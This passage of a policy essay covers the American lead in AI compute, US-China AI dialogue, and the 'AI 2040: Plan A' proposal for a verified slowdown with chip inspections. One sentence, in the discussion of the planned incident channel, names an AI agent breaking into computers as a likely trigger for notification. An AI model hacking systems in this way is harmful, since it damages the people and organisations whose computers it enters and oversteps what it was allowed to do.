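The American lead also depends on foreign factories. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Much of the memory these chips need comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. To make the most advanced chips, TSMC needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and ASML needs mirrors from the German company Zeiss. TSMC has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, but replacing the whole supply chain would take far longer than a year.

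These suppliers' governments can therefore affect how long the lead lasts. American export controls on chipmaking machines work only if the Netherlands and Japan apply similar ones, because Dutch and Japanese companies could otherwise sell to China. An ally that disliked Washington's plans for powerful AI could ask for access to the models, or a role in setting the rules, in return for its help.

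A war or blockade around Taiwan could stop most of the supply. If American compute then stopped growing while Chinese compute doubled every year, the sevenfold American advantage that Wang reports would disappear in a little under three years. The advantage would probably last longer, because Chinese companies also rely on smuggled or rented chips that TSMC made.

Electricity is another weakness. Wang writes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. If American companies build data centres abroad to get enough power, they will also depend on host governments.

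### Cooperation in late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' accounts differ on the dialogue's name and the timing of the next exchange. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due "by November 2026". The Chinese version uses "AI" throughout and gives the timing as "in November 2026". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the agreement was part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs and trade, so a trade dispute could easily disrupt it.

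*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of AI. A shared test could help even without a treaty, because each government would learn what worries the other.

The planned US-China AI incident channel needs a lot of work before it can function. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. A likely trigger for notification is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes Chris McGuire, who said that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the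 relationship could currently support. He said China is behind but close enough to believe that it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation.

The main agreement among companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It could make American companies trust one another more, but no Chinese company signed it.

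Some employees want their governments to go further. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter was more cautious than Amodei's later essay of almost the same name, because the signers asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown.

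### A verified slowdown

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret.

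Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because so few factories can make them. They then use sales records to trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Both countries raise their limits on AI capability at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment.

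Neither country trusts the other, so verification has to answer several questions:

- Where are the chips?
- Are they serving customers or training a more capable model?
- How many are missing?
- Could a hidden project do something dangerous with the missing ones?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to check where chips are, physical inspections and devices on the chips that report their location. Inspections could start immediately, but each side would have to let foreigners into its data centres. Checking what the chips are doing requires new equipment. Alexander says this equipment would take one to two years to develop, which is longer than the American lead, so governments would have to start work well before they needed a deal.

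Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is optimistic about verifying some kinds of agreement but much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Few armies would let a rival examine their drones. A deal could therefore cover data centres but leave out much of military AI.

AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a hidden project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The second estimate probably depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, 1.5% of a country's chips can do as much after 3.8 years as all of them can today. If it grows only 1.5-fold a year, this takes more than ten years. Superintelligence may need far more compute than today's total, but a deal that didn't also slow the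 spread of better algorithms could still become unsafe much sooner than planned. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

Even perfect verification wouldn't settle what to do about a violation. The plan relies on each country being able to destroy the other's AI chips if the deal breaks down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. In the scenario, the American and Chinese leaders settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other. The critique argues that governments would want a better procedure before making their economies so vulnerable to each other. A reply defending the plan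 says that the arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present even without one.

The inspections could also give governments access to almost everything people ask AI to do. The reply accepts that governments might drop the plan's privacy protections, but argues that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives.

No deal is likely to last forever. Alexander notes that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore wants the countries to finish the necessary safety work within a decade or two. Such an agreement, like a lead, provides limited time, but it could provide ten years instead of one.

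### Does a lead help in bargaining?

A leader can use its lead to make offers and threats. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the American lead over China to buy time and increase this leverage. But a follower may refuse a deal that would keep it behind, much as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no terms would suit both sides. Plan A would let Chinese companies see American algorithms and catch up, so Washington would probably reject it. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

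A small model can help to test this. Suppose a race ends in disaster for both countries with probability *r* and otherwise gives the leader a share *w* of the benefits of AI. A deal lowers the risk to *d* and gives the leader a share *s*. The leader gains from the deal if

(1 − d)s > (1 − r)w,

and the follower gains if

(1 − d)(1 − s) > (1 − r)(1 − w).

If the two sides agree about these numbers and the deal reduces the risk at all, some *s* makes both better off. A bigger lead raises *w*, so the leader can demand better terms, but it doesn't affect whether a deal is possible.

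Suppose the leader would get 70% of the benefits from a race. If a deal cuts the risk of disaster from 40% to 10%, the leader gains from any share above 47%, so even the equal split that Plan A comes close to offering would be worth accepting. If the deal only cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, the leader needs at least 66%, and Friedman is right that it would refuse an equal split.

The two sides may also disagree about who would win, which is the difficulty McGuire raises about a rival that believes it can catch up. Suppose the follower expects to catch up and get half of the benefits from a race, while the leader still expects 70%. In the low-risk case, the follower won't let the leader have more than 53% and the leader won't take less than 66%, so they can't agree. In the high-risk case, the follower would let the leader have up to 67%, and they can still agree. This example suggests that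 convincing both governments of the danger would do more for an agreement than adding a few months to the lead.

The reply to the critique of Plan A adds that the side that is falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. This is true if the deal would make the two sides equal and the side that is behind knows it. According to the critique, China is unlikely to see an eight-month lag in AI models as a threat when it is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity.

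The United States could also begin without a treaty. AI Futures Project proposes that it first limit the risk its own companies can take to a level it could achieve alone, then adjust the limit according to what China does. The United States could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up. Even this informal arrangement depends on better verification, because each side would need to see enough of the other's work to know which was happening.
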